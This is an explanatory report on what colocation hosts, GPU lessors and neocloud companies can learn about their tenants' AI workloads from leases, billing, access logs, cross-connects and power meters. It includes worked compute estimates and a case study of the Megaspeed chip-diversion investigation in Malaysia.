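# What Colocation Hosts, Bare-Metal Lessors and Neoclouds Can See of Their Tenants' AI Workloads

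## Who owns and runs each layer of a GPU data center

A GPU data center is a building full of servers that do most of their work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Artificial intelligence developers use these data centers for training, which sets a model's numerical parameters (its weights) through weeks of computation on a large body of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Few developers own everything this takes. A large training run may take place in one company's building, on a second company's chips, under a rental contract with a third, for the benefit of a fourth. Each company keeps records, mostly to get paid and to keep the machines running. Governments, lenders and the companies themselves have begun to ask whether an outsider could work out from those records who is behind a particular run.

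In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that firms supplying computing power should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks keep records and check identities to hinder money laundering. They call all such firms "compute providers" and have in mind the companies that own and operate data centers. This category is sensible for drafting a law but too coarse for tracing an AI workload, because the building and the chips often belong to different companies, which know different things.

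### The layers and the contracts between them

The site owner owns the land, the building and the power connection. The colocation host rents out space, power and cooling in that building to tenants who bring their own servers. One company often fills both roles, though a lease can separate them. Core Scientific's *Form 10-K* (2026), the data center company's annual report to the US securities regulator, counts ten sites in seven states that the company "owned or leased" at the end of 2025. Where it leases, someone else owns the site. Electricity comes under a separate supply agreement with a utility. Core Scientific lists the utility for each site (Denton Municipal Electric for 394 megawatts near Dallas, Alabama Power for 50 at Auburn). The substation may belong to the power provider, the local utility or Core Scientific.

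Hosts and tenants size colocation leases more by megawatts than by floor area, because AI servers draw so much power. Core Scientific puts a traditional rack at 5 to 15 kilowatts and an AI rack at 50 or more, increasingly above 100. Large leases often run for ten years or longer and cover a whole hall or building. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays nearly all the running costs, including power, maintenance, taxes and insurance. Under a modified gross lease, the host keeps some of those costs and bills the tenant separately for power. Either kind often includes a take-or-pay clause, which obliges the tenant to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so the fixed part of the bill doesn't show whether the machines ran at all.

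The legal owner of the chips need not be the company that customers deal with. GPUs cost enough that companies borrow against them. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out GPUs, finances most of its building this way, through what its *2025 Annual Report* describes as "asset-level debt supported by take-or-pay customer contracts". The lender relies on particular machines and on the payments that customers have promised for their use, so it has a reason to read the customer contracts. The borrower is often a subsidiary that exists only to hold the chips and the contracts. The GPUs may then belong to a company no customer has heard of, bound to the lender by a loan agreement and to its parent by a lease or service agreement.

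CoreWeave is a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs, often in buildings it leases from others. Most of its customers sign multi-year contracts for a fixed amount of capacity, also take-or-pay, and some pay as they go. A bare-metal lessor supplies less. It rents out whole physical servers, on which tenants run their own operating systems. The two businesses overlap, because CoreWeave's managed service also runs on bare-metal machines, without a hypervisor (the software that splits one computer into several virtual ones). CoreWeave keeps its tenants apart with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors.

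The customer who signs the contract may not be the one running the workload. A sub-lessee, or intermediary, rents capacity and resells it under its own agreement. The end user is the organization whose staff log in and run the workload, usually under the terms of service of whoever gave them the account. The sponsor pays for the run and benefits from it. For example, if a bank hires a consulting firm to train a fraud-detection model and the consultants log in, the firm is the end user and the bank is the sponsor. No data center company has any reason to hold the consulting agreement that connects them.

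Each of these contracts binds only companies in adjacent layers, as a delay in 2025 showed. Fortune (2025), reporting on CoreWeave's November earnings call, quoted its chief executive, Michael Intrator, on "a third-party data-center developer who is behind schedule". The affected customer agreed to later delivery and expiry dates, so the contract kept its full value. CoreWeave had to renegotiate with that customer because of a delay by a developer with which the customer very likely had no contract.

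One company can also occupy several layers. At the end of 2025 Core Scientific was running about 135,500 bitcoin-mining machines for itself, which made it host, chip owner, end user and sponsor at once. It hosted another 15,900 machines for other miners, and its staff deployed, monitored and repaired that equipment, work that colocation tenants do for themselves. The company's role therefore has to be determined from the contract, not just its name. Roles can also change. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, in 2025, but the acquisition was off by November, as Structure Research noted in *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025). CoreWeave has since told its shareholders that it increasingly looks to build from the ground up.

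### An ordinary chain: Core Scientific and CoreWeave

CoreWeave and Core Scientific have done business since February 2024, when CoreWeave contracted for 16 megawatts at Core Scientific's site in Austin, Texas. A contract for 200 megawatts followed in June, and by early 2025 CoreWeave had used its options to bring the total to about 590. The capacity took longer to build. On the third-quarter earnings call in November 2026, Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, said CoreWeave was paying for 485 megawatts on five campuses, up from 120 at the start of the year, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The leases run for twelve years. In its results for the same quarter, Core Scientific (2026) reported colocation revenue of $215.4 million, up from $15.0 million a year earlier.

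Core Scientific supplies the space, power, cooling and building security, CoreWeave installs the GPUs and runs a cloud on them, and CoreWeave's customers run the workloads. Core Scientific and CoreWeave are both listed on Nasdaq and must describe their business to investors, so this arrangement is a fair test of how much the public record contains when no one is trying to hide anything.

Core Scientific names one colocation customer, CoreWeave, in its annual report. CoreWeave accounted for 100 percent of colocation revenue, and Core Scientific warns investors about this dependence. The disclosure does not cover the next layer, CoreWeave's own customers, because they are not customers of Core Scientific.

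CoreWeave names more of its customers, though unevenly. According to Fortune (2025), its filing for the March 2025 stock market listing attributed 62 percent of 2024 revenue to Microsoft and 15 percent to an unnamed company, and listed Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Cohere and Mistral as other customers. A passage from a CoreWeave filing, copied on the wiki page *Primary documents*, adds OpenAI, which committed in March 2025 to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. In its annual report for 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that no customer made up more than 35 percent of its revenue backlog, down from 85 percent at the start of the year, but gave no name with the figure. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) lists new customers such as Canva and Wayve, and existing customers that bought more, including OpenAI, Cohere and Perplexity.

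These statements still leave two gaps. First, none of them ties a customer to a building. CoreWeave operated 43 data centers at the end of 2025, so a reader who knows that OpenAI is a customer and Core Scientific is a landlord still cannot tell whether OpenAI's work runs in a Core Scientific hall. Second, when a cloud company such as Microsoft rents GPUs from another cloud company, the workload may be its own or a customer's, and a reader cannot tell which from a revenue share.

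It is normal for the customer behind the 15 percent to go unnamed. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer brings in a tenth or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer. Landlords also leave tenants unnamed. In May 2026, the developer Hut 8 signed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion and described the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). A missing name is therefore weak evidence of concealment, at least at this end of the market.

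Sometimes the name that does appear is misleading. In July 2026 Core Scientific and the chip maker AMD jointly announced that AMD would secure more than 500 megawatts of capacity for "end customer deployments". On the November call, Core Scientific's executives also described a 530-megawatt agreement with AMD. But in a regulatory filing on the deal, Core Scientific (2026) reports that AMD leases 377 megawatts at three sites, and a tenant identified only as "Neocloud" leases 152 megawatts at two others, for a total of 529. More than a quarter of the capacity announced as AMD's therefore appears to be leased to an unnamed cloud company. All three firms also signed a credit support agreement, a type of contract in which one party guarantees or otherwise supports another's payments. AMD is a chip supplier, a tenant and a party to another tenant's lease arrangements, and it says the machines are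 for model builders, cloud providers and enterprises further down the chain.

### Six kinds of record

Records about a workload fall into six kinds. In the table, a management controller is a small separate computer inside a server that lets the server's owner monitor it, restart it and reinstall its software. Telemetry means the readings that hardware and system software report continuously, such as a GPU's power draw and temperature.

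| Kind of record | A typical entry | What the entry identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, including leases and loan documents | A twelve-year lease of a hall | The legal entities that signed |
| Billing | An invoice for a month of power or GPU hours | The payer and its bank account |
| Physical access | A badge opening a door at 2 a.m. | A person and usually an employer |
| Network | The traffic between two addresses in an hour | An address, perhaps the company that registered it |
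| Server management | A restart through the management controller | A machine and an administrator's account |
| Telemetry and job logs | Power draw over a night; a job's start, end and number of GPUs | A machine, a job number or a user name |

Entries lower in the table tend to contain more about the work and less about legal persons. There are exceptions. For example, if a researcher types a company's name into a job title, the name appears in the log even if the lease omits it. Copies of a record can also sit in several places. CoreWeave, for instance, lets customers stream audit and telemetry data into their own security systems.

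The distinction between content and metadata applies across the six kinds. Content is the data, code, model weights and outputs of a workload. Workload metadata is everything else about it, such as its time, size, account, power use and traffic volume. When a hospital trains a model on medical records, the text of the records is content, while the fact that the hospital's account copied 40 terabytes into storage on a Tuesday night is metadata. Some records are harder to classify. Weights & Biases, which CoreWeave bought in 2025, makes tools that developers use to track their experiments, including how a model's error falls during training. The error curve is only a list of numbers, but it belongs with content because the customer's own code produces it.

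### Naming the workload and naming the sponsor

Heim and colleagues argue that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to develop methods for telling large-scale training from inference and for measuring how much computation a job used. More detailed information, such as which data went into a model, would require access to the customer's code and data. They also list evasion among the unsolved problems, since a customer can try to disguise one kind of job as another.

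The measuring is simple arithmetic. Take 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is above the 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their utilization and how long they ran can calculate the total without opening a file or using any names.

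A provider can know what a cluster is being used for without knowing who is using it, and vice versa. It might be certain that a cluster spent the summer training a large model but know only that the account belongs to a reseller. Or it might have a signed contract with a famous AI developer but be unsure whether the machines are training a model or serving one. The hardware alone doesn't show which, because CoreWeave, for example, designs its data centers so that customers can move capacity between training and inference as their needs change.

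Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records that link usage to "real-world actors", which would connect the type of workload to the company sponsoring it. These records can identify the sponsor only as reliably as the account does. When the sponsor holds the account, the provider's billing department already knows who it is. When an intermediary holds the account, the provider can classify the workload perfectly and still attribute it to the wrong company.

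### Four questions

People often mean different things when they argue over whether a data center company "knows" what its tenants do. They may mean what it could observe, what it records, what its contract lets it inspect, or what the law requires it to check. An English landlord, for example, could hear a good deal through the wall, but he writes down the rent. The tenancy agreement lets him in to inspect the boiler after giving notice, and the law requires him to check that the tenant has the right to live in the country, which he might never have asked about otherwise. The same four distinctions apply to every party in a GPU data center.

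A party's equipment and its position in the chain limit what it could observe. What it can offer an investigator a year later also depends on what it records and how long it keeps those records, so a party with excellent instruments and short retention may have less to offer than one that keeps basic records for longer. Contracts further limit what a party may look at. For example, a provider may be technically able to read a customer's disk, but a confidentiality clause may forbid it or allow it only while the provider is repairing a fault.

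What the law requires an operator to ask its customers varies by country, and within the United States it now depends partly on the remote-access rule of November 2026. Data center laws can be demanding without requiring anyone to disclose whose computation a site runs. Texas, for example, enacted a law in June 2025 that covers any customer drawing more than 75 megawatts at a single site. According to Core Scientific's summary, such a customer must help pay for grid connections, disclose duplicate connection requests, and either keep backup generation or be able to cut its load in an emergency.

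## A colocation hall: power meters, door logs and work orders

In a colocation hall, the tenant owns the servers, and the host supplies the room, electricity, cooling and guards. The host has no account on the machines and little commercial reason to care what they compute. It still collects extensive records on the tenant because it has to send bills, keep strangers out and stop the hall from overheating.

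Two of the largest hosts, Equinix and Digital Realty, publish enough of their terms, privacy notices and audit reports to show what goes into that file. Equinix sets out colocation terms in an End User License Agreement for US state and local governments. A company taking ten megawatts for AI would negotiate its own contract and might get different terms on inspection or confidentiality, so the agreement mainly shows Equinix's starting terms.

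### The customer file

The file begins with an order, which identifies the customer, the space and the price. The host probably runs a credit check at about the same time. Digital Realty's *Privacy Practices* lists credit reference agencies among the company's sources of personal data, and a landlord that expects ten or more years of rent has good reason to find out who stands behind a new tenant. When the tenant's own credit is weak, the host will want a parent company or another backer to sign a guarantee. The guarantor may be closer to the sponsor of the computing than the tenant is. In Core Scientific's deal with an unnamed neocloud tenant, AMD also signed the credit support agreement.

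The company that pays can differ from the customer. Equinix lets customers buy through a reseller or other "Billing Partner", which pays the invoices. If the partner doesn't pay, Equinix can collect from the customer, so it needs to know who the customer is. An investigator who looked only at incoming payments would find the partner, not the tenant named in the order.

The same contract forbids a tenant to sublicense its space without Equinix's written consent. If the tenant complies, Equinix knows the name of anyone who has taken over part of the space. But the clause covers floor space, and a cloud company that rents out GPU time over the internet keeps its floor space to itself, so its customers probably never trigger the clause. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* also covers people who use the services through a customer and makes the customer responsible for their compliance, so Equinix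 can bind these people to its rules without learning their names.

Hosts can also collect data on logins to the web portal that tenants use to order services and manage access. Equinix's *Privacy Statement* (2025) says the company may collect a portal user's IP address, associated location and network provider. Digital Realty also records the dates and times of portal connections. A host may therefore have evidence that a company with an address in one country manages its hall from another, although a user can easily hide their location by routing the connection through a third country.

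### People and crates

Equinix requires each tenant to keep an up-to-date list of the people who may enter on its behalf, including employees, consultants, contractors and a sublicensee's staff. Anyone accompanying a listed person also counts as authorized, so the list alone won't cover everyone who went in. Visitor records cover the rest. For its data centers, Equinix lists the visitor's name, business association, job title, phone number, photograph and certain biometric data, such as a hand scan. Digital Realty lists government-approved identification, vehicle registration numbers, camera footage, and the date, time and location of each access.

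Door logs contain more information about individual people than any of the host's other records, but usually not about the researchers who train a model, because they log in from elsewhere. Staff visit a hall to install servers, replace failed parts and lay cable. If the tenant is a neocloud, the log will mostly show its technicians and those of its suppliers. An engineer from the sponsor might come once to inspect the machines before the first payment, and the record of that visit would be valuable evidence if the log lists the engineer's employer correctly.

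Neither company's notice gives a fixed retention period for such records. Digital Realty notes that local law may restrict how long it keeps camera recordings and biometric data, and it keeps some business records for legally required minimum periods. An investigator who arrives a year after a training run may therefore find the invoices but no video of the people who came to set it up.

The host learns less from deliveries. Tenants schedule shipments through the Equinix portal, so the host knows when crates arrive. For shipments from abroad, Equinix will not act as importer of record, the party legally responsible for the customs declaration, and it takes no responsibility for the entry, valuation or classification of the goods. The tenant, its customs broker and the customs authority hold the papers that state which chips were in the crate and what they cost. Local law in Brazil requires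 customers to show invoices for their shipments.

### Cross-connects

A cross-connect is a cable that runs from the tenant's space to another customer, a telecommunications carrier or a network exchange in the same building or campus. Equinix defines its cross-connects as "simply physical media, not circuits". To lay a cable, the host has to know where both ends go. The two ends are the "A side" and the "Z side" in Equinix's ordering software, and customers can look up the locations and free patch panel ports for each.

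The cross-connect order may be the host's best evidence of whom a tenant works with, because it names both of the customers being connected. Suppose an AI developer keeps its training data in its own cage and pays for a cable to a neocloud's GPUs down the corridor. The host can link the two companies from the order without reading any traffic. A neocloud's cable to a carrier is much less informative, because it identifies only the carrier, which may be bringing in traffic from hundreds of the neocloud's customers.

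The host doesn't normally watch what passes through these cables. Equinix says it does not monitor cross-connects and leaves tenants to monitor their own traffic. Its service guarantee covers only failures of the physical medium.

The host can see more when the tenant buys internet access or an exchange port from it, because that traffic runs through the host's own equipment. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report*, an independent audit of its German data centers, describes routers and switches that forward data between internal networks and Ethernet exchanges. A company that runs such devices can count the traffic through them. The audit excludes cross-connects, internet access and exchange services, so it doesn't cover how Digital Realty handles records of them.

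### Remote hands

When a server fails at night, a tenant with nobody nearby can pay the host's staff to deal with it. The industry calls this service remote hands, and Equinix sells it as Smart Hands. Equinix limits it to "visual and physical support of hardware" and excludes application support and access to customer data. Its examples are moving and uncrating equipment, labeling it, taking inventory and installing cables.

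When a tenant asks the host's technician to inventory its equipment, the resulting list could be the host's most precise information about the hardware. It would typically include models and serial numbers, from which the host can count GPUs and the manufacturer can trace the original buyer. But a tenant with enough technicians of its own may never request an inventory, in which case the host won't have this list.

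Some tickets can let the host's staff see more of a tenant's work than "visual and physical" suggests. Equinix's *IBX Policies*, an index of its policy documents, includes one on requests for remote console access through Smart Hands. A console is the screen and keyboard connection to a machine, and a technician who uses it may see an error message or a server name that contains a customer's or project's name. The index also lists policies for a managed private cloud and a "Managed AI Factory". A tenant who buys one of those has hired Equinix to run systems as well as house them, so the promises in the colocation contract no longer cover the whole relationship.

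### What hosts rule out

Hosts' published promises about data are broad. According to its license agreement, Equinix does not access, use, process or monitor any data that customers store or transmit, and it neither manages nor monitors their equipment. The agreement also provides that merely placing equipment in an Equinix building does not disclose the information on it to Equinix. Equinix's privacy statement repeats that the company does not "access or process" data on customers' colocated equipment "in any manner". Centersquare, another host, makes a similar statement in its *Customer Privacy Policy*.

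Audits indirectly confirm this division of labor. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of a service company's controls against a standard list of criteria. Telehouse (2026), a London-based host, marked several criteria as not applicable, including those on controlling access to software and data. It explained that logical access, meaning access through software, was "not relevant" to a service consisting of physical security and environmental protection. Digital Realty limits its report to suites and cabinets, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power.

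Digital Realty's audit is stronger evidence than Telehouse's. Telehouse's auditor, BDO, assessed whether the controls were well designed as of 28 February 2026 but did not test whether they worked. Digital Realty's auditor tested the controls throughout 2023 and concluded that they had operated effectively. The Digital Realty audit gives an investigator some reason to trust a door log from Frankfurt that year, but no reason to expect a record of what the servers were doing.

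These promises describe normal service, but a host could still take possession of the machines. If a customer hasn't removed its equipment within ten days after an order ends, Equinix may remove and store it, then sell it after 30 days' notice. Equinix can also stop a tenant with overdue bills from taking equipment away. The tenant's disks could then spend months in the host's storeroom. The removal clause covers storage and sale but has no terms for the data, so the tenant's own encryption would be the main protection.

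Authorities can also demand whatever information the host has. Equinix's confidentiality clause allows disclosure when a law, regulation or court order requires it, but no more than necessary. Both companies' privacy notices allow them to give personal data to law enforcement. Such a demand would produce names, dates, cable routes and electricity readings, but not the tenant's files, because the host has no copy of them.

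### Cages and single-tenant halls

A private cage is a fenced area inside a shared hall. Equinix fits the cage door with an additional card reader or biometric scanner. The host's staff have less reason to walk past caged racks, but the host gets a more detailed door log than it would for an open row of cabinets. Equinix customers can also order two-factor authentication, readers on the inside of the door, and a rule that two people must present their credentials together. With an inside reader, the log shows how long each visit lasted as well as when it began.

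A tenant that leases a whole hall or building can keep much more from the host. It may post its own guards, run its own badge system and so hold the door log, bring in its own fiber, and employ enough technicians never to need remote hands. Under a triple-net lease it may also hold the electricity account, in which case the utility has the meter readings and the landlord may have little beyond the lease, the guarantee and its own maintenance notes. Large AI leases often cover a whole hall or building, so hosts may know the least about the largest runs. Arrangements vary, though, and Core Scientific still supplies power, cooling and building security in the halls it leases to CoreWeave.

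The company that holds the visitor records can be hard to identify. At its xScale sites, built for very large customers, Equinix shares responsibility for personal data with a partner and the partner's subsidiaries. The contract with the customer or contractor names the legal entities involved.

### From megawatts to operations

Power readings are normally a host's most direct evidence of the computing itself. Equinix's *Power Consumption Report Column Definitions* describes a daily report that breaks consumption down by cage, cabinet, circuit or meter. The cabinet version gives the average draw, the highest reading of the day, the average of those peaks over 30 days and the total energy in kilowatt-hours. If the meter records every 15 minutes, the daily peak is the highest of 96 readings. The most detailed version marks which meters Equinix uses for billing. According to Equinix's *Power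 Allocation, Usage and Policy Update* (2026), invoices state the contracted power and, where applicable, the energy used.

Data centers often feed a cabinet through two independent circuits, so that one can fail without shutting down the servers. Equinix reports the primary and redundant draw separately, so anyone who uses these figures has to add the two. If a tenant split its load evenly between the circuits and an investigator read only the primary column, the estimate would be half the true draw. When no readings survive, the contract's draw cap, the maximum power that the tenant may use, still limits how many machines could have been running.

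The cooling system gives a rough second measure of power use, since nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Digital Realty's engineers monitor conditions through a building management system. This second measure is mostly useful as a check on the meter, because any power a tenant somehow kept from being metered would still produce heat.

Take a tenant whose meters show a steady 10 megawatts for 90 days, and assume that it fills the hall with Nvidia H100 GPUs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server's processors, memory, fans and network equipment brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts. The tenant then has about 7,100 GPUs:

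10,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 7,100

Each can perform roughly 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Over the 90 days, the hall could therefore perform at most:

7,100 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 operations

No cluster runs at peak speed for three months, because the chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. At 35 percent of peak, the total is about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The tenant would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 after about 47 days. The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which applied in the United States until January 2025, was 10^26. At the same efficiency, reaching it would take about 470 days in this hall, or 90 days in a hall drawing 52 megawatts.

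The estimate depends on assumptions about the hardware and the meter. If the 10 megawatts include cooling, and cooling adds 30 percent to what the servers draw, there are only about 5,500 GPUs and the realistic total falls to about 1.5 × 10^25. If the tenant has newer chips that do twice as many operations per unit of energy, the total doubles to 3.8 × 10^25. A host that has never seen an inventory could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which matters when the total is near the legal threshold.

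The calculation gives an upper limit on the size of any run that took place entirely in this hall. The tenant may instead have used the same energy for twenty small experiments or for answering users' requests. If the hall handled only one part of a larger run across several sites, the calculation doesn't limit the size of the whole run. The meter would show the same 10 megawatts whether the tenant was training its own model or renting the GPUs to a reseller whose customer is unknown to the hall's staff.

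### The shape of the load

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI computation and rates power monitoring as ready for use today, though only for coarse detection. Ansari writes that large training runs produce distinctive, sustained high-power profiles and gives the example of the language model BLOOM, which consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as three modern AI racks use. A run of that size would be too small to notice in the total power use of a 10-megawatt hall, but cabinet-level readings could show it if the run had those cabinets to itself.

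A large training run can also make the hall's load rise and fall within seconds. The GPUs typically work in step, each computing on its own share of the data and then exchanging results with the others before the next step. Their power draw falls while they wait for the exchange and rises when they resume. Because these dips happen at the same moment, they add up, whereas dips from unrelated jobs would average out. At 700 watts each, the GPUs in the 10-megawatt hall draw about 5 megawatts. If every GPU cut its draw by a third during the exchange, the hall's load would drop by about 1.7 megawatts and then jump back, perhaps every few seconds. The load drops for longer when the run pauses to save a copy of the model or when it crashes.

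Swings of that size can strain electrical equipment, so the host has a reason to notice them. Equinix prohibits tenants from interfering electrically with its operations or with other customers. Once Equinix reports such interference, the tenant has an hour to stop it, offer an acceptable plan or authorize Equinix to act. Equinix may terminate the contract after more than three cases in a year. A training run that causes interference might therefore leave complaints and engineering plans in the customer file, including the tenant's own account of what its machines were doing. The ordinary power report probably wouldn't show the problem, because readings taken every 15 minutes are too infrequent to trace a cycle of a few seconds. The host would need to use faster instruments and keep their data.

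Published measurements suggest that training has a recognizable power signature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) cite Latif and colleagues (2025), who measured it on servers with eight H100s, and Patel and colleagues (2023), who found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference across a fleet in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A colocation host is worse placed than either team because it sees the combined draw of machines whose hardware and schedule it may not know. It also can't read the GPU sensors that Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier relies on. Ansari points out that no published study quantifies how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training, and regulators would need that figure before they could act on a meter reading.

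Many other workloads could cause such mistakes. Ansari names climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling as jobs that power readings alone can't separate from AI training. Simulations spread over many processors also often compute and exchange results in step, so a regular pulse doesn't prove that a tenant is training. Bitcoin mining, which Core Scientific does alongside hosting, produces a high, steady load. Inference tends to follow its users' waking hours, but an operator can fill the quiet hours with less urgent work. Training operators have a legitimate reason to smooth their load with batteries or filler computation, since the swings are hard on the equipment. A flat reading on the host's meter could therefore come from mining, inference or training.

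## Megaspeed and its landlords in Malaysia

Two colocation hosts in Malaysia had to decide what to do about Megaspeed International, a tenant under US investigation. There is no public evidence that either used its own meters or door logs to decide. Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud that split off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the US Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges when they described their investigation in November 2026.

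Press coverage tends to conflate two suspicions about Megaspeed. One is that its chips were physically sent to China, which requires a US license for Nvidia's most powerful models. The other is that Chinese companies used the chips over the internet while the machines stayed in Southeast Asia, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. A landlord is well placed to notice servers leaving for China, because they no longer draw power in its hall, but remote use by Chinese companies leaves almost no trace in the building.

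### What the halls could show

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, had reserved 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying a Bloomberg report. DayOne Data Centers, based in Singapore, rented 18 megawatts to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix.

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, Bridge's space could have powered at most about 49,000 GPUs and DayOne's about 13,000. Metered power use would be far more informative. A draw close to the maximum for a year would be good evidence that the servers were still there. A low draw would be much weaker evidence that they were missing, because a tenant may install its machines in stages or lack customers.

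Neither landlord has published any readings. According to The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China*, Bloomberg learned of Megaspeed's service contracts at the Bridge site from documents, and Bridge responded that it was "not in a position to divulge customer information".

Megaspeed's books had more detail about who was paying. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, rented computing power from Megaspeed in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Data centre financing may hit the brakes*. Reuters reported on documents recording $13.3 billion of orders, deposits and other deals. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes one entry, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, under an agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.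 Apex was buying computing capacity, and the hardware was to stay in data centers outside China. The documents don't identify the end users or show that any hardware went to China.

The deposit comes to about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Such a rack draws around 135 kilowatts, so 615 of them would need about 83 megawatts, more than four times what Speedmatrix rented from DayOne. The gap isn't evidence of diversion, because the records also cover projects in Thailand and Indonesia, and a deposit can pay for machines that haven't arrived. Someone with both the order and the lease could ask where the other racks were meant to go, but DayOne would normally have only the lease.

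Finding out who controlled the tenant was probably no easier. Singapore's government has described Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, as its former chief executive and one of its key controllers. Police there warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They also investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence of offenses. A landlord using a questionnaire would have relied on the company's answers, without police powers to check them.

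### Boxes, visits and counts

In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia because of doubts about the size of its purchases. Nvidia hardware was still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. US officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already reached China. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* places the hardware at the Sedenak technology park in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

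A tenant might leave servers in boxes for weeks because it is waiting for cables or cooling. The building's operator could have used routine records to tell whether Megaspeed later installed the servers or moved them out. Power readings would have climbed if Megaspeed had unpacked the machines and switched them on. If a truck had collected the boxes instead, the readings would have stayed flat, and the site's delivery or vehicle records might have included the truck. An inspector who visits for a day would not see what happened to the boxes afterward.

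In May 2025 the investigators asked Nvidia, Megaspeed's supplier, for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that controlled goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. They interviewed Alice Huang, who was still chief executive. The two departments made these events public only on November 16, 2026, as The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* reported.

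Nvidia was not obliged to tell Megaspeed's landlords that it had banned the company. Legal 500 notes that a supplier can cut off a customer that is not on any government list, so a landlord that searched those lists for the tenant's name would have found nothing. The ban may not have covered Speedmatrix, the name on DayOne's lease. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, publicly asked whether it did, and Commerce had not answered when the opinion site RedState covered the exchange in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

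Nvidia also visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of chips going to China, according to its spokesman, John Rizzo. Nvidia later said its inquiry had also shown that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. Yet Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the two departments gave no reason for that decision. A supplier might stop selling as a precaution during an investigation, so the decision doesn't necessarily contradict the inquiry's findings.

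None of these accounts compares the number of chips found with the number sold. A proper count would start from the manufacturers' lists of serial numbers and look for every machine at every site within a few days, so that a company couldn't show inspectors the same servers twice. It would also have to account for machines the company had legitimately resold or returned for repair. Spot checks can't do this, even when both sides are honest. In a separate smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that one defendant helped organize sham inspections, according to Park (2025), in *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

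Megaspeed says that reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no illicit transfers. On November 12, 2026, it announced that it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. If the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations, others could check its work. A total alone would be much weaker evidence, especially since Megaspeed is paying for the census.

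### Bridge replaces its tenant

In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders in a memo that Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles, would take over all 68.4 megawatts. Bridge gave no reason in the memo. According to ServerNews, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Bridge had broken with Megaspeed after the US began investigating Megaspeed's ownership.

By then the suspicions had been public for about four months. The New York Times had published its investigation in October 2025, and Bloomberg had reported in December on the US inquiry into Megaspeed's ownership. No government had put Megaspeed on a list or ordered Bridge to do anything.

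Bridge also had a lot of debt. In March 2025 it borrowed $2.8 billion from a group with more than 11 lead banks, according to Capacity's *Bridge Data Centres secures $2.8bn to drive Asia-Pacific expansion*. JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed about $120 million. In early 2026 Bridge was trying to raise billions more. Lenders in the region, like CoreWeave's, often take customer contracts as security. The government investigation, which Bridge probably learned of from the press, is the most likely trigger for Bridge's action, and the need to reassure banks gave the company a strong reason to act quickly. Nothing published suggests that Bridge found anything wrong in its own hall.

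The new tenant, Zenlayer, is also a cloud provider. Unless its contract with Bridge requires it to disclose its customers, Bridge may know no more than before about who uses the machines.

Bloomberg had reported Nvidia servers at Bridge's sites in the autumn of 2025, but it was unclear what happened to them after the tenant changed. If the servers were moved, Bridge's loading records would probably show when they left and which carrier took them, and perhaps the next address. Megaspeed may instead have sold them in place, in which case the evidence would be a sale contract rather than a loading record.

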